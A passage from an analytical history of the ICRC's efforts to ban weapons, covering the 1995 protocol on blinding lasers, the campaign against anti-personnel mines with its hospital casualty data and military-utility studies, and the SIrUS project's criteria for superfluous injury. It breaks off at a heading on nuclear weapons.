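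The ICRC also sought out organisations that could speak with authority about blindness. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union, the Blinded Veterans Association and the World Veterans Association all joined its call. They partly filled the role that victims play in other campaigns, since doctors could vouch for the medical claims and veterans could say what soldiers feared. Some of the language was exaggerated. The World Medical Association called the development of these weapons "one of the biggest public health issues facing the world today", although no army had then issued them in significant numbers.

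The landmine issue, which had far more public attention, both helped and hindered the effort to ban blinding lasers. The European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union all endorsed a laser ban in 1995 by adding it to resolutions about mines.

### Why the Pentagon changed its mind

By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol in the preparatory group. Only the United States opposed it outright, but the conference would probably decide by consensus, so that one objection could prevent adoption. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, told the group that the difficulties for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits". Britain and France accepted the aim but worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face prosecution.

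That spring the China North Industries Corporation (Norinco) displayed a tripod-mounted "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring or dizzying the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major application, and its specifications gave a range of two to three kilometres for direct eye injury. Meanwhile, the US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. The Army described it as a weapon against optical equipment, but also stated that it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck writes that the two products helped the ban's supporters, despite looking like a setback, because ministries could no longer treat the weapons as a distant prospect.

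In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, many previously unknown to the public. It had used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the Army's legal review of the rifle-mounted laser. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had already written to President Clinton and the defence secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban. Clinton had replied in February that work on lasers would take time away from landmines. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress signed another letter to Perry.

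By then the Pentagon was reviewing its policy, after an episode in Somalia that Arkin describes. In January 1995 the military sent three experimental lasers there to cover the withdrawal of UN forces, and the commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, forbade his troops to use them to dazzle or temporarily blind people. An "intense and often emotional" debate followed over the summer. Perry found little enthusiasm for blinding among senior officers. Jan Lodal, a deputy undersecretary of defence, later said that whether or not blinding was legal, many people were uncomfortable with it and there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

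On 31 August the Army awarded the contract for the rifle-mounted laser. The next day Perry announced that the department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban them. Unenhanced vision means the naked eye, or an eye with ordinary glasses. Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had worded the policy to protect every existing programme, including the rifle laser, because an army could say it aimed such lasers only at binoculars and gunsights. The suspicion was reasonable but proved wrong about the rifle laser. On 5 October, while the conference was still meeting, the Pentagon ordered the Army to end that programme.

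### From one sentence to four articles

In its 1994 report the ICRC had weighed four ways of wording a ban. States could ban a type of weapon, certain uses of it, any weapon with a certain effect, or a kind of behaviour whatever the weapon. The ICRC saw that a ban by type would be difficult because some lasers had two purposes. A ban on weapons whose primary effect was to damage eyesight would lead to arguments about which effect was primary, and would not cover soldiers who misused rangefinders. In August 1994 it therefore proposed a rule about behaviour: "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited." A second sentence barred the use of laser weapons against people's eyesight. Several governments would not accept a ban on blinding that did not specify the weapon.

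The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who chaired the laser negotiations, set aside only four half-days for them because the conference was mainly about mines. China, which had not taken a position, declared at the first session that it was ready to negotiate. The conference adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, the CCW's fourth protocol, on 13 October.

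Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, wording that closely follows Perry's announcement. In the negotiations, France took "specifically" to mean exclusively, and Britain preferred "primarily". On either reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose. The ICRC's delegate persuaded the others to add that the ban applies whether blinding is the weapon's "sole combat function" or one of several. Article 1 also forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone, as Austria had proposed. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification, which they had no time to negotiate.

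Article 2 replaced the ICRC's general rule against blinding. The chairman's draft had forbidden anyone to use laser beams to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States wanted the duty to fall on governments, so that individual soldiers would not face prosecution. Germany's delegation replied that the conference should worry more about potential victims than potential war criminals. After informal talks on the evening of 3 October, the delegates settled on a duty for states to take "all feasible precautions", including training, against permanent blindness when they use any laser system. Doswald-Beck takes this to mean that a commander may not order soldiers to blind the enemy with a rangefinder, although the article contains no explicit prohibition.

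Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, and the delegates added a reference to lasers used against optical equipment. This is the protocol's most serious gap. While a laser aimed at an electronic sensor destroys the sensor, one aimed at ordinary binoculars leaves them intact and blinds the person looking through them. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is direct and deliberate, so the exception cannot cover it. Arkin concluded that the protocol, read literally, protects only the naked eye. Carnahan thought anti-optics lasers lawful and useful, especially against snipers, because injuring a sniper's sighting eye ends the threat with little other harm.

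Article 4 defines permanent blindness as a seriously disabling loss of vision with no prospect of recovery, and equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen scale. Someone below that threshold cannot see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200. The ICRC had brought an eye specialist, Professor Marshall, to Vienna to explain that a description of the disability would work better than such a scale, which measures blurring, because a laser destroys part of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number so that states could tell whether anyone had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed it.

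The table compares the adopted text with the ICRC's proposal of August 1994.

| Conduct | ICRC proposal | Protocol IV |
|---|---|---|
| Using a laser designed to blind the naked eye | Banned | Banned |
| Deliberately turning a rangefinder on soldiers' eyes | Banned | No explicit ban; states must take precautions |
| Aiming an anti-optics laser at a soldier with binoculars | Banned | Disputed |
| Dazzling soldiers temporarily | Probably banned | Not covered |
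| Blinding by some means other than a laser | Banned | Not covered |
| Transferring blinding lasers to others | Not covered | Banned |
| Producing or stockpiling them | Not covered | Not covered |

The protocol is therefore narrower than the proposal in most respects but stronger on transfers. It has no procedure for checking compliance. Austria suggested a modest duty to consult, which India supported, but the delegates ran out of time. The protocol also does not specify whether it applies in civil wars. The delegates had planned to copy that clause from the mines protocol, but negotiations on that protocol broke down. They did record a general agreement that the laser protocol should apply in civil wars.

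The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998 with 27 ratifications, according to an ICRC statement that day, reproduced by the Acronym Institute. That week, Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998) warned of a boom in "dazzling" lasers that could be disguised blinding weapons. The concern followed from the wording of Article 1, which covers only weapons designed to cause permanent damage. The ICRC had long argued that nobody could reliably dazzle people on a battlefield without blinding some of them, because the two effects require nearly the same energy.

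### Which factor mattered most

The ICRC described the protocol as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet used in battle. That is broadly true, although British warships had carried a laser to dazzle pilots in the early 1980s. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that the ICRC counted an American soldier hurt in the 1991 Gulf War among the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. According to Human Rights Watch, the soldier saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker while looking through a rangefinder, and doctors found injuries consistent with laser burns, but this does not establish that the laser was a weapon.

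The weapon's low military value probably mattered most. At the 1991 expert meeting, one participant said he would find it hard to justify buying laser rifles for the infantry. They would add weight, cost, training and batteries, and a soldier would have to hit the eyes of a man who was running and ducking. Four years later, Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on the American programmes and concluded that the weapons had very limited use. Even Carnahan, who defended using lasers against aircraft and optical sights, conceded that a rifle built to blind the naked eye had marginal military value at best, like the expanding dum-dum bullet that states banned in 1899. He thought there was a good case that such a rifle was already illegal.

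But this does not explain the timing. The weapon was no more useful in January 1995, when the United States opposed any protocol, than it was in September. The Norinco leaflet, the Human Rights Watch report and the letter from Congress all came between those dates, as the Vienna conference approached. Public pressure probably forced the Pentagon to decide, and once it looked closely it found little reason to defend the weapon. The same pressure might well have failed against a weapon that commanders valued. In Vienna the same governments deadlocked over landmines, which many armies relied on.

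The ICRC's contribution came mostly before 1995. By the time Washington changed its policy, the ICRC's expert meetings and its work with Sweden had produced a draft text, a body of medical evidence and a majority among interested states. Without the American reversal, this work could have ended in another failed resolution.

Institutions seeking to ban blinding lasers had advantages that they will seldom have with other new technologies. Doctors could forecast the injury with confidence because industrial and laboratory lasers had already caused it. One study cited by Human Rights Watch counted 180 accidental eye injuries from lasers in the United States between 1964 and 1994, most of which caused a permanent loss of function. The weapon had a single effect, and negotiators could define it in a sentence without restricting the rangefinders that armies wanted to keep. A conference on the relevant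 treaty was already scheduled.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, nonetheless offered the protocol as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons. It acknowledged that these weapons form a broad class and could transform warfare, which blinding lasers would not have done, but argued that this difference made a ban more urgent. The difference strengthens the humanitarian case, but it also means that governments would be giving up something they expect to need, which they were not doing in 1995.

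## Recording harm: anti-personnel mines

Governments gave up blinding lasers before armies depended on them. Anti-personnel mines were a much older weapon, and armies and guerrillas had laid tens of millions by 1994, when the ICRC asked states to ban them. The ICRC's surgeons were already operating on the victims, so it did not have to forecast the harm as it had with lasers. Its difficulty was that most armies considered mines indispensable.

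Soldiers first used anti-personnel mines to stop the enemy from lifting anti-tank mines by hand. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), anti-personnel mines contain 10 to 250 grams of explosive and go off under a weight of roughly 5 to 50 kilograms, so a small child can set one off. Because the victim triggers the mine, no soldier chooses the target at that moment. Mines from the Second World War were still injuring people in Libya fifty years later.

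### What the surgeons recorded

In 1991 Robin Coupland, an ICRC surgeon, and Adriaan Korver described the injuries of 754 mine victims at two ICRC hospitals. According to *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, a later medical study, their description was an important basis of the campaign against mines. They sorted the injuries into patterns according to what the victim had been doing:

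- People who step on a buried mine usually lose a foot or leg, and the blast often injures the other leg, the genitals and the arms.
- People who set off a fragmentation mine, often by touching a tripwire, may have wounds anywhere on the body.
- People who are handling a mine, such as mine clearers or curious children, have severe wounds to the hands and face and often lose their sight.

*Antipersonnel mines*, an article in a journal for eye-health workers, explains why people injured by mines put such a strain on a hospital. The surgeon has to cut away all the dead and contaminated tissue, leave the wound open, and close it in another operation four or five days later. If the wound is stitched at once, it becomes infected and breaks open. Patients may stay for months. They also need more blood than other war wounded, and transfusions in a hospital without a full laboratory service may infect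 them with hepatitis B or HIV. Those who lose a leg need an artificial one, which wears out, and children need replacements as they grow.

The ICRC began a database of its war-wounded patients in July 1990. Coupland and Russbach (1994), in *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines*, reported that the database held records from five hospitals of 17,414 people wounded in the conflicts in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sudan. They had detailed data on 3,264 mine victims. Surgeons had amputated one leg from 1,284 of these patients (39.3 percent) and both legs from another 110. Coupland and Russbach give the hospital death rate as 3.8 percent, although the 143 deaths they report come to 4.4 percent.

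The share of civilians mattered most to the legal argument, but it was hard to establish because wounded fighters may have had good reason to say they were civilians. Coupland and Russbach counted all female patients and all males under 16 or over 50 as noncombatants, which gave 1,057 people, or 32.4 percent. This method treats every man of fighting age as a possible fighter, so it probably undercounts civilians, even if some of the boys were soldiers.

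A few years later, a hospital in Erbil, in Iraqi Kurdistan, recorded directly whether patients were civilians. *Landmine injuries at the Emergency Management Center in Erbil, Iraq* reports that 97 percent of the hospital's 285 mine patients were civilians, but only 36 percent were women or aged 18 and under. The ICRC's method would probably have counted most of these civilians as possible fighters. More of the patients in ICRC hospitals would have been soldiers, because those hospitals served countries still at war, but the ICRC's figure of 32.4 percent is still best read as a minimum.

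Hospital records also leave out everyone who never reached a hospital. Coupland and Russbach estimated that fewer than 10 percent of Afghan mine victims were admitted to an ICRC hospital. Bounding mines, which jump to about waist height before exploding, kill everyone who sets them off, so surgeons saw many leg wounds but few victims of bounding mines.

For worldwide totals, the ICRC had to rely on much rougher, conflicting estimates. A 1993 expert paper calculated that clearing Afghanistan would take 4,300 years at the current rate, while the United Nations put the figure for the whole world at 1,100 years. The usual estimate of casualties was 2,000 a month, but the ICRC's register of mine incidents, begun in 1995, contained 7,404 casualties for 1996, or about 620 a month. Sommaruga (1997), in *International Conference for the Total Prohibition of Anti-personnel Mines*, argued that the register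 probably captured only a small fraction of incidents, and that 2,000 might therefore be too low. But nobody knew the actual fraction, so the register was equally consistent with 2,000 being too high.

The case for a ban did not depend on an exact count of mine victims. After the communist government in Kabul fell in April 1992, refugees began to return, and the number of mine victims in ICRC hospitals on the Afghan border rose markedly. Injuries from most weapons decline when the fighting does, so this rise was good evidence that the harm came from the mine itself and would continue however the war ended.

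### From the hospitals to Montreux

Military doctors had seldom written about mine injuries except as combat casualties. Coupland and Russbach thought the world might have recognised the humanitarian problem earlier if the doctors had done so. The ICRC's medical division therefore organised a symposium at Montreux, in Switzerland, in April 1993, to establish the scale of the problem worldwide. The sixty participants included surgeons, officers, diplomats, lawyers and mine clearers.

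Participants generally felt that a total ban was the best solution, partly because it is easier to police than restrictions. But according to the ICRC, a number of them considered it unrealistic. Manufacturers were producing between five and ten million anti-personnel mines a year, and dealers in about thirty countries traded them secretly. Governments would also refuse a ban unless their armed forces accepted it, and the officers at Montreux could hardly imagine fighting without mines. The participants asked for a wider military opinion on whether mines were really essential.

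The ICRC sought military experts' opinion on anti-personnel mines in Geneva from 10 to 12 January 1994. Most of the experts it invited were career military engineers, and it let them write the report. In the ICRC's *Symposium d'experts militaires sur l'utilité militaire des mines antipersonnel*, they described mines as highly effective. They wrote that mines delay an attacker, steer him toward ground where other weapons can hit him, and frighten his troops. They added that mines work continuously and, unlike soldiers, are not affected by low morale.

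The experts then scored mines and the alternatives from 0 to 2 on a list of military purposes. Only mines and home-made explosive devices fully met military requirements. Barbed wire, ditches, flooding, and supporting fire from the ground or the air met them in part. Mines also received the worst possible score for the problems they cause after a war. The experts admitted that soldiers may be unable to mark and record a minefield properly during a retreat or a sudden encounter with the enemy, but they blamed irregular forces for most of the harm.

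### The decision of February 1994

The ICRC asked soldiers whether they could do without anti-personnel mines, and they said they could not. A few weeks later, it called for a total ban.

The ICRC had previously relied on rules on use, such as those in the CCW. That convention's protocol on mines required armies to aim them only at military objectives, take all "feasible" precautions to protect civilians, and record the location of "pre-planned" minefields, a term nobody had defined. The protocol did not cover civil wars, where most of the suffering occurred, or require anyone to clear mines afterwards. By the end of 1995 only 57 states had joined the convention, compared with 186 for the Geneva Conventions.

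In the report it sent to states in February 1994, the ICRC questioned whether rules on the use of mines could work at all, rather than asking only for tighter ones. Such rules assume that fighters will obey them and that civilians will be safe if they do, and the ICRC considered both assumptions false. Even if an engineer follows the rules and carefully lays a minefield against enemy infantry, the mines still endanger the people who live there after the armies leave.

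The report also cited the 1925 treaty on poison gas. Most of the delegates called gas barbaric and outlawed it without weighing its military value against the suffering it caused. The ICRC argued that the later history of chemical weapons would have been very different if the delegates had merely told armies to aim gas at military targets. It added that a breach of a ban is much easier to prove than a breach of a rule on use. Finding a prohibited mine is enough to establish a violation, but showing that an army took too few precautions requires finding out what its soldiers knew and did.

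The ICRC suggested that states should again prohibit weapons outright when their effects are particularly cruel and their use is "not indispensable". Its surgeons had supplied the evidence of cruelty, but its military experts had just reported that anti-personnel mines were indispensable. Sommaruga later said that the ICRC had based its call on the experience of its medical staff. That seems accurate, and it means the ICRC judged the mines' military value before it had much evidence for its judgement. It commissioned a study of the question only afterwards.

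The argument that mines are cruel could have rested on the suffering of soldiers as well as civilians. *Antipersonnel mines* objects that the attention given to women and children had obscured the rule against superfluous injury, which protects combatants. One Canadian mine contained 9.4 grams of explosive and a Soviet one 240 grams, although either would put a soldier out of action. In the late 1950s the British developed a mine that fired a rifle bullet and would have left a cleaner wound, but nobody produced it. Alone, however, this argument supports a limit on the size of the charge, so the case for banning every anti-personnel mine depended on the harm to civilians.

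### Why safer mines were not enough

Several governments offered a compromise. Manufacturers could fit mines with a timer that blows them up after a set period, or with a battery that runs down and leaves them inert. They could also add enough metal for a detector to find. The Montreux participants had preferred self-destruction, because the explosion removes the danger and warns people that other mines may be nearby.

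But self-destruct timers sometimes fail. The average failure rate cited at Montreux was about 10 percent. An aircraft can scatter up to 600 mines in one sortie, and at that rate 60 would stay live. In its 1996 study the ICRC set the acceptable success rate at 99.6 percent, the standard for humanitarian mine clearance, because below that level clearers would still have to search the ground just as slowly. A contractor clearing Kuwait after the 1991 Gulf War reported that about 1,700 American mines had not destroyed themselves on time.

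Supporters replied that a battery could back up the timer and raise the rate to 99.9 percent, which would pass the ICRC's test. The ICRC answered that this would require strict factory inspection, which no government had proposed, and careful laying, which soldiers in combat often cannot manage. The mines would also endanger civilians until the timers ran out, and an army could keep laying new ones. Poor armies and insurgents would go on buying ordinary mines from the estimated 100 million in the world's stockpiles. This last point is the strongest, since it would hold even if every timer worked.

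Adding metal to mines would cost little, and the experts at Montreux saw little military reason not to. The metal helps deminers find mines, though they may have to check hundreds of metal scraps for each mine they find. It does not protect a civilian who steps on one, as Sandoz pointed out in *Mine ban a fight of "human compassion"* in 1996, after states had adopted modest requirements of both kinds.

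### Appealing to the public

When the review conference in Vienna deadlocked over mines in the autumn of 1995, Sommaruga concluded that there was "little political will for dramatic change" and said the solution would have to rely on "the dictates of the public conscience", a phrase from the Martens Clause. The ICRC then used advertisements to appeal to the public.

The ICRC launched its first mass campaign for a new rule of law on 22 November 1995, with the message "Landmines must be stopped". The London agency Abbott Mead Vickers BBDO devised advertisements for print, television and radio (ICRC, 1995). Archbishop Desmond Tutu, Elie Wiesel, the Dalai Lama and other Nobel peace laureates joined the appeal. The ICRC timed the campaign to put pressure on the next sessions of the review conference, in January and April 1996. National Societies were to take up the campaign in their own countries.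 ICRC delegations also showed hundreds of journalists and officials around mined countries, and hosted Princess Diana's visit to Angola.

Media companies ran the advertisements for free. Maresca and Maslen estimate that the donated space was worth more than $3 million and that the potential audience was over 700 million people, though audience size is weak evidence of how many people changed their minds. By mid-1996, 22 states had renounced anti-personnel mines for their own forces, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines was lobbying the same governments, so it is hard to say how much the advertisements contributed.

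Sommaruga told the launch audience that mines killed or crippled three people every hour, which restated the uncertain estimate of 2,000 a month more vividly. The campaign also sought to influence people outside governments. Sommaruga explained in 1997 that the ICRC wanted fighters to refuse to use mines because their consciences and communities would not tolerate them, whether or not the fighters knew the law.

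### Asking what mines had achieved

Defence ministries still insisted that mines were essential, but few offered evidence, and the ICRC could find no public study of the question. It commissioned one from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had been a combat engineer and weapons researcher and later advised the United Nations on mine clearance. Peter Herby and Louise Doswald-Beck of the ICRC's legal division helped edit the study.

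Blagden reviewed 26 conflicts, from the North African campaign of 1942 to the border war between Ecuador and Peru in 1995. He found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in deciding the outcome. At best they had given a marginal tactical advantage under demanding conditions. These are some of the cases:

| Case | What armies did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1951–53 | UN forces laid extensive minefields around their positions | Chinese infantry often passed through them in mass attacks, and the Chinese took mines from them for their own use |
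| India and Pakistan, 1947–71 | Both sides mapped their minefields, exchanged the maps and cleared the land soon afterwards | Negligible civilian casualties, and a marginal effect on the wars |
| Rhodesia, 1974–80 | The army laid long barriers against guerrillas | Guerrillas dug through a 25-metre belt in about two hours, and still crossed after the army had widened it to 2 kilometres |
| Namibia, 1988 | South Africa planned a 30-kilometre minefield | Engineers advised that an enemy could go round it in about 30 minutes, and the army dropped the plan |
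| Kuwait, 1991 | Iraq laid an estimated 9 million mines | An American division expected to need 18 hours to break through and took 2 |

The study also undermined the claim that mines need no upkeep once soldiers have laid them. Colonel A.J. Roussouw, a South African engineer, reported that animals wandered into the minefields around his army's bases and died there, and soldiers had to go in to remove the carcasses. Soldiers were injured because some mines had shifted by up to 30 centimetres and others had floated to the surface after heavy rain.

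In February 1996, eight military specialists from eight countries, including Blagden, met in Geneva and unanimously agreed that the appalling humanitarian consequences of mines far outweighed their limited military utility. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed this view, among them Sir Peter de la Billière, who had commanded British forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Nineteen of the 55 came from Peru and Slovenia, and none came from the United States, Russia, China or South Korea. Norman Schwarzkopf, the American general who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, and fifteen other American commanders separately appealed for a ban.

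Blagden's test, whether mines had decided wars, was severe. Few weapons decide a war alone, and officers who wanted to keep mines claimed only that they slow an attack and save defenders' lives. His evidence against that more modest claim was thinner. He had only open sources, and military historians had rarely recorded what anti-personnel mines did, so he may have found few successes partly because few were recorded. A 1994 analysis commissioned by the Pentagon is more persuasive. In it, the Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that anti-personnel mines were much less useful than anti-tank mines, and that it would take "an especially demanding set of assumptions" about future wars for them to be too valuable to consider for arms control.

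The war in Ukraine has weakened Blagden's argument that anti-personnel mines would matter less as armies fought more from armoured vehicles and sent fewer soldiers forward on foot. Infantry there have again made many attacks on foot, and dense Russian minefields did much to slow Ukraine's 2023 offensive, although many of those mines were anti-tank.

Ten officers from eight countries reviewed the study in 2004, at a conference of states that had joined the mine treaty. According to the ICRC, they reaffirmed it and called the anti-personnel mine as obsolete as the sword and the pike. They accepted that newer studies had found a role for the weapon, but one that other weapons could fill. The review was hardly independent, since at least two of the ten had signed the 1996 conclusions or a similar declaration in Manila in 1997.

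### Korea and the disciplined army

The United States made the best-known case for an exception. In 1995 the US Army argued that mines save American soldiers' lives and allow a smaller force to do more. Congress then voted for a one-year moratorium on their use, to begin in 1999, but exempted recognised borders and demilitarised zones such as the one between the two Koreas.

Blagden answered by citing the Korean War, where minefields had failed to stop massed infantry and had hindered the troops who laid them. Five Australians became casualties in an unmarked field that Canadian soldiers had laid, and some patrols were so afraid of the "safe lanes" that they went no further than the edge of the minefield. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the US Marine Corps, said he knew of no situation in that war in which American mines had truly channelled the enemy.

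This only partly answers the American argument. Since 1953 the border has stayed in one place, under constant watch by well-trained troops, and few civilians can enter the zone. These conditions are close to those in which Blagden's experts accepted that mines can have some effect. The better reply is that once one exposed border justifies the weapon, other governments can say the same of theirs. Finland, too, told the ICRC that it needed mines against an invasion, and it has since left the treaty. Sommaruga argued that clear prohibitions are easier to promote and put into practice than complicated ones, and pointed to the bans on exploding and expanding bullets, which began with limited support and later became binding on all states.

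After the study accused several armies of keeping incomplete records in Vietnam, the Australian defence minister, Ian McLachlan, wrote in May 1996 that Australian engineers had fenced, marked and recorded their minefields and had cleared them before leaving. The ICRC printed his letter in the study. India and Pakistan are an even better example of disciplined use, but the experts noted that such discipline depended on favourable conditions. The wars were short and fairly static, professional armies fought them, mines played a small part, and the land was valuable enough for both sides to want it cleared quickly.

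Even armies that use mines carefully add to the problem through the arms trade. Almost all the mines used in the world's wars came from major manufacturing countries, which had probably designed them for their own forces. Manufacturers sought foreign buyers to recover their costs, and during the Cold War governments gave mines to allied armies and guerrillas. Insurgents can build their own, as they did in El Salvador, but home-made mines take more labour, are hard to waterproof and stop working sooner. The military engineers who met in January 1994 defended mines on almost every other point, but they too expected fighters who had to improvise to lay fewer.

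## The search for a general test: the SIrUS project and nuclear weapons

The ICRC spent five years on expert meetings and reports before it asked states to ban blinding lasers, and its evidence against mines came from people they had already injured. In the late 1990s its medical staff looked for a faster method, a single test that any government could apply to any weapon, including one no army had yet bought. They based the test on the rule against superfluous injury, which states had accepted in the nineteenth century without agreeing on how much injury is superfluous.

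The SIrUS project grew out of a symposium on doctors and weapons that the ICRC held at Montreux in March 1996. Until then, politicians and lawyers had usually called a weapon "abhorrent" because the public recoiled from it. Participants thought doctors, who saw the wounds, could supply a more objective measure. The project took its name from the initials of "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Robin Coupland, the ICRC surgeon who had helped to classify mine injuries, edited its report in 1997.

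### Four criteria

*Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (Coupland, 1998) began by separating the effects of a weapon's design from the effects of how people use it. A modern rifle bullet's design determines how much energy it can release in the body, up to 2,500 joules, but the user chooses the target. The SIrUS project dealt only with the effects of design, because a government can foresee those before it buys the weapon.

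Coupland also objected to the usual practice of banning a technology, because manufacturers can get around the wording. The dum-dum bullets that states banned in 1899 have an exposed lead tip, so they splay open in the body and leave large wounds. A manufacturer can produce much the same wound by making a permitted bullet fly faster. A law that described the wound instead of the bullet would prohibit both.

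To define an abnormal injury, the experts first had to establish what was normal. They combined the ICRC's hospital database, which by then covered 26,636 wounded people, with figures from military medical journals. The figures for weapons that injure by bullets, fragments or blast were fairly consistent across the wars of the previous fifty years. The experts proposed that a weapon causes superfluous injury if its design produces any one of four effects. The table compares these effects with the figures for ordinary weapons and for a buried mine that explodes underfoot.

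| Criterion | Bullets and fragments | Buried mine |
|---|---|---|
| A specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement | None specific to the weapon | Met: loss of a foot or leg |
| More than 25% of victims die in the field, or more than 5% in hospital | At most 22% in the field; in hospital, 4.0% for fragments and 4.6% for bullets | Met: 6.2% of patients with amputations died in hospital |
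| Grade 3 wounds, the largest in the Red Cross classification | 8.3% of fragment wounds and 9.9% of bullet wounds | Met: the typical injury |
| No well-recognised and proven treatment | Treatment well established | Not met: surgeons know how to treat the wound |

Buried mines routinely take off a foot or leg, so they plainly meet the first criterion, and meeting one is enough. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Of the 3,028 mine patients who reached an ICRC hospital within a day, 4.0 percent died, the same rate as for fragment wounds. The rate exceeds 5 percent only among the 890 who lost a limb, and with 55 deaths in a group that size, the excess could be due to chance.

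The result also depended partly on the choice of baseline. The experts left out buried mines when they worked out the normal effects of "conventional" weapons, even though mines were in wide use. If they had included mines, a lost leg would have counted as an ordinary result of war. Coupland pointed out that every weapon that states had already prohibited met at least one criterion. This supports the criteria less than it seems to, because the experts knew which weapons were banned when they chose the criteria.

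Coupland also had to make an exception for anti-tank weapons, which often kill the crew and so appear to meet the second criterion. He accepted that the criterion could not settle their legality, because armies need them.

### Half the equation

Government lawyers made the same point about weapons in general. The ICRC presented the SIrUS project to government experts in May 1999 and again in January 2001, at Jongny-sur-Vevey in Switzerland. At least twenty states, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain, attended the second meeting (Daoust 2001, *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project*).

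McClelland, the British Army lawyer who reviewed the army's new weapons, reported in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003) that the legal objection caused the most unease. The objection was that the project measured injury but left out what the army needed to achieve, and so supplied "only half the equation". The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, had already included military need in the rule in July 1996, when it defined unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". *New wars, new weapons?* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002) quotes this definition.

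W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army and represented Washington in these talks, was harsher. His *International Legal Initiatives to Restrict Military Small Arms Ammunition* (2010) used the history of the rifle bullet to show that a test based only on wounds would miss why armies adopt a weapon. By 1910 the major armies had replaced round-nosed bullets with pointed ones. Germany's new bullet had a range of 3,800 yards, compared with 2,700 for the old one. Pointed bullets are also more likely to turn sideways in the body at close range and break up, which makes the wound worse. Governments decided that the extra range and accuracy were worth it.

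Parks also reported an argument that Christopher Greenwood, a British lawyer and later a judge at the International Court of Justice, made at a 2001 workshop on bullet wounds. Greenwood said that a weapon may injure its target more severely and yet be safer for bystanders. Counter-terrorist units use expanding bullets partly because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. Greenwood held that suffering is not unnecessary if a soldier inflicts it to protect civilians. Coupland had no answer to this within his own scheme, because the project excluded effects on bystanders from the start.

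Parks also argued that the ICRC had no authority to judge weapons, and that SIrUS was an attempt to take the decision away from governments. On the first point, he overlooked the Movement's Statutes, which give the ICRC the task of preparing developments in the law. His second point is stronger, because a government that accepted a limit of 5 percent on hospital deaths would have let a panel made up mostly of doctors rule out weapons its army wanted.

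Coupland defended the project by writing that it only separated the effects of conventional weapons from all other effects, leaving others to make the legal and moral judgement. Doctors, he argued, could then help to limit suffering without calling any weapon acceptable. By April 1999 thirteen national medical associations had endorsed the project. But Coupland had also offered the criteria as a way to determine which weapons break the rule, so governments had good reason to read them as a judgement.

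Later in 1999 the ICRC amended the proposal. A state would first establish whether a weapon's design causes any of the listed effects, then weigh those effects against the weapon's military utility and ask whether another lawful weapon could serve the same purpose. This met most of the legal objection, but SIrUS lost the appeal of a test based on numbers, because nobody had a figure for military utility to compare with the figures for deaths and wounds. Daoust and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who met in 2001 did not broadly accept even this version, and some of the experts also criticised the wound data. Later that year Parks (2001), in *Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms*, told an arms industry audience that the ICRC had "reallocated its priorities" and let the project lapse.

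### From a test to a checklist

The experts of 2001 did agree that states should take the review of new weapons more seriously, and McClelland credits SIrUS with reviving interest in it. The ICRC then published *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand 2006) for the officials who carry out reviews. The guide, to which Coupland contributed, kept most of the SIrUS questions but dropped the thresholds. Reviewers should ask how large the wounds will be, how many victims will die, whether the weapon causes a disability specific to its design, and whether a reasonably equipped hospital could treat the injury, then weigh the answers against the weapon's military purpose. The guide recommends extra questions for weapons that injure by unfamiliar means. Only six states had by then shown the ICRC their review procedures, so in most countries outsiders could not tell whether officials asked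 these questions.

After SIrUS, the superfluous injury rule still looked like a poor basis for banning a weapon that armies value, because doctors can measure the injury but armies hold most of the evidence about the weapon's usefulness. The rule had helped the case against blinding lasers, which the Pentagon did not need.

Coupland also hoped that the criteria would give substance to the Martens Clause. He thought people were especially repelled by weapons such as nerve gas and blinding lasers, whose designers had used medical knowledge to attack a particular organ or function. If doctors could describe such effects precisely, the public could object before any army used the weapon. This plausibly explains what disturbs people, but it gives lawyers no way to judge how much disturbance makes a weapon illegal. The 2006 guide lists the Martens Clause among the rules a reviewer must consider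 but does not explain how to find out what the public conscience requires.

### Nuclear weapons before the Court

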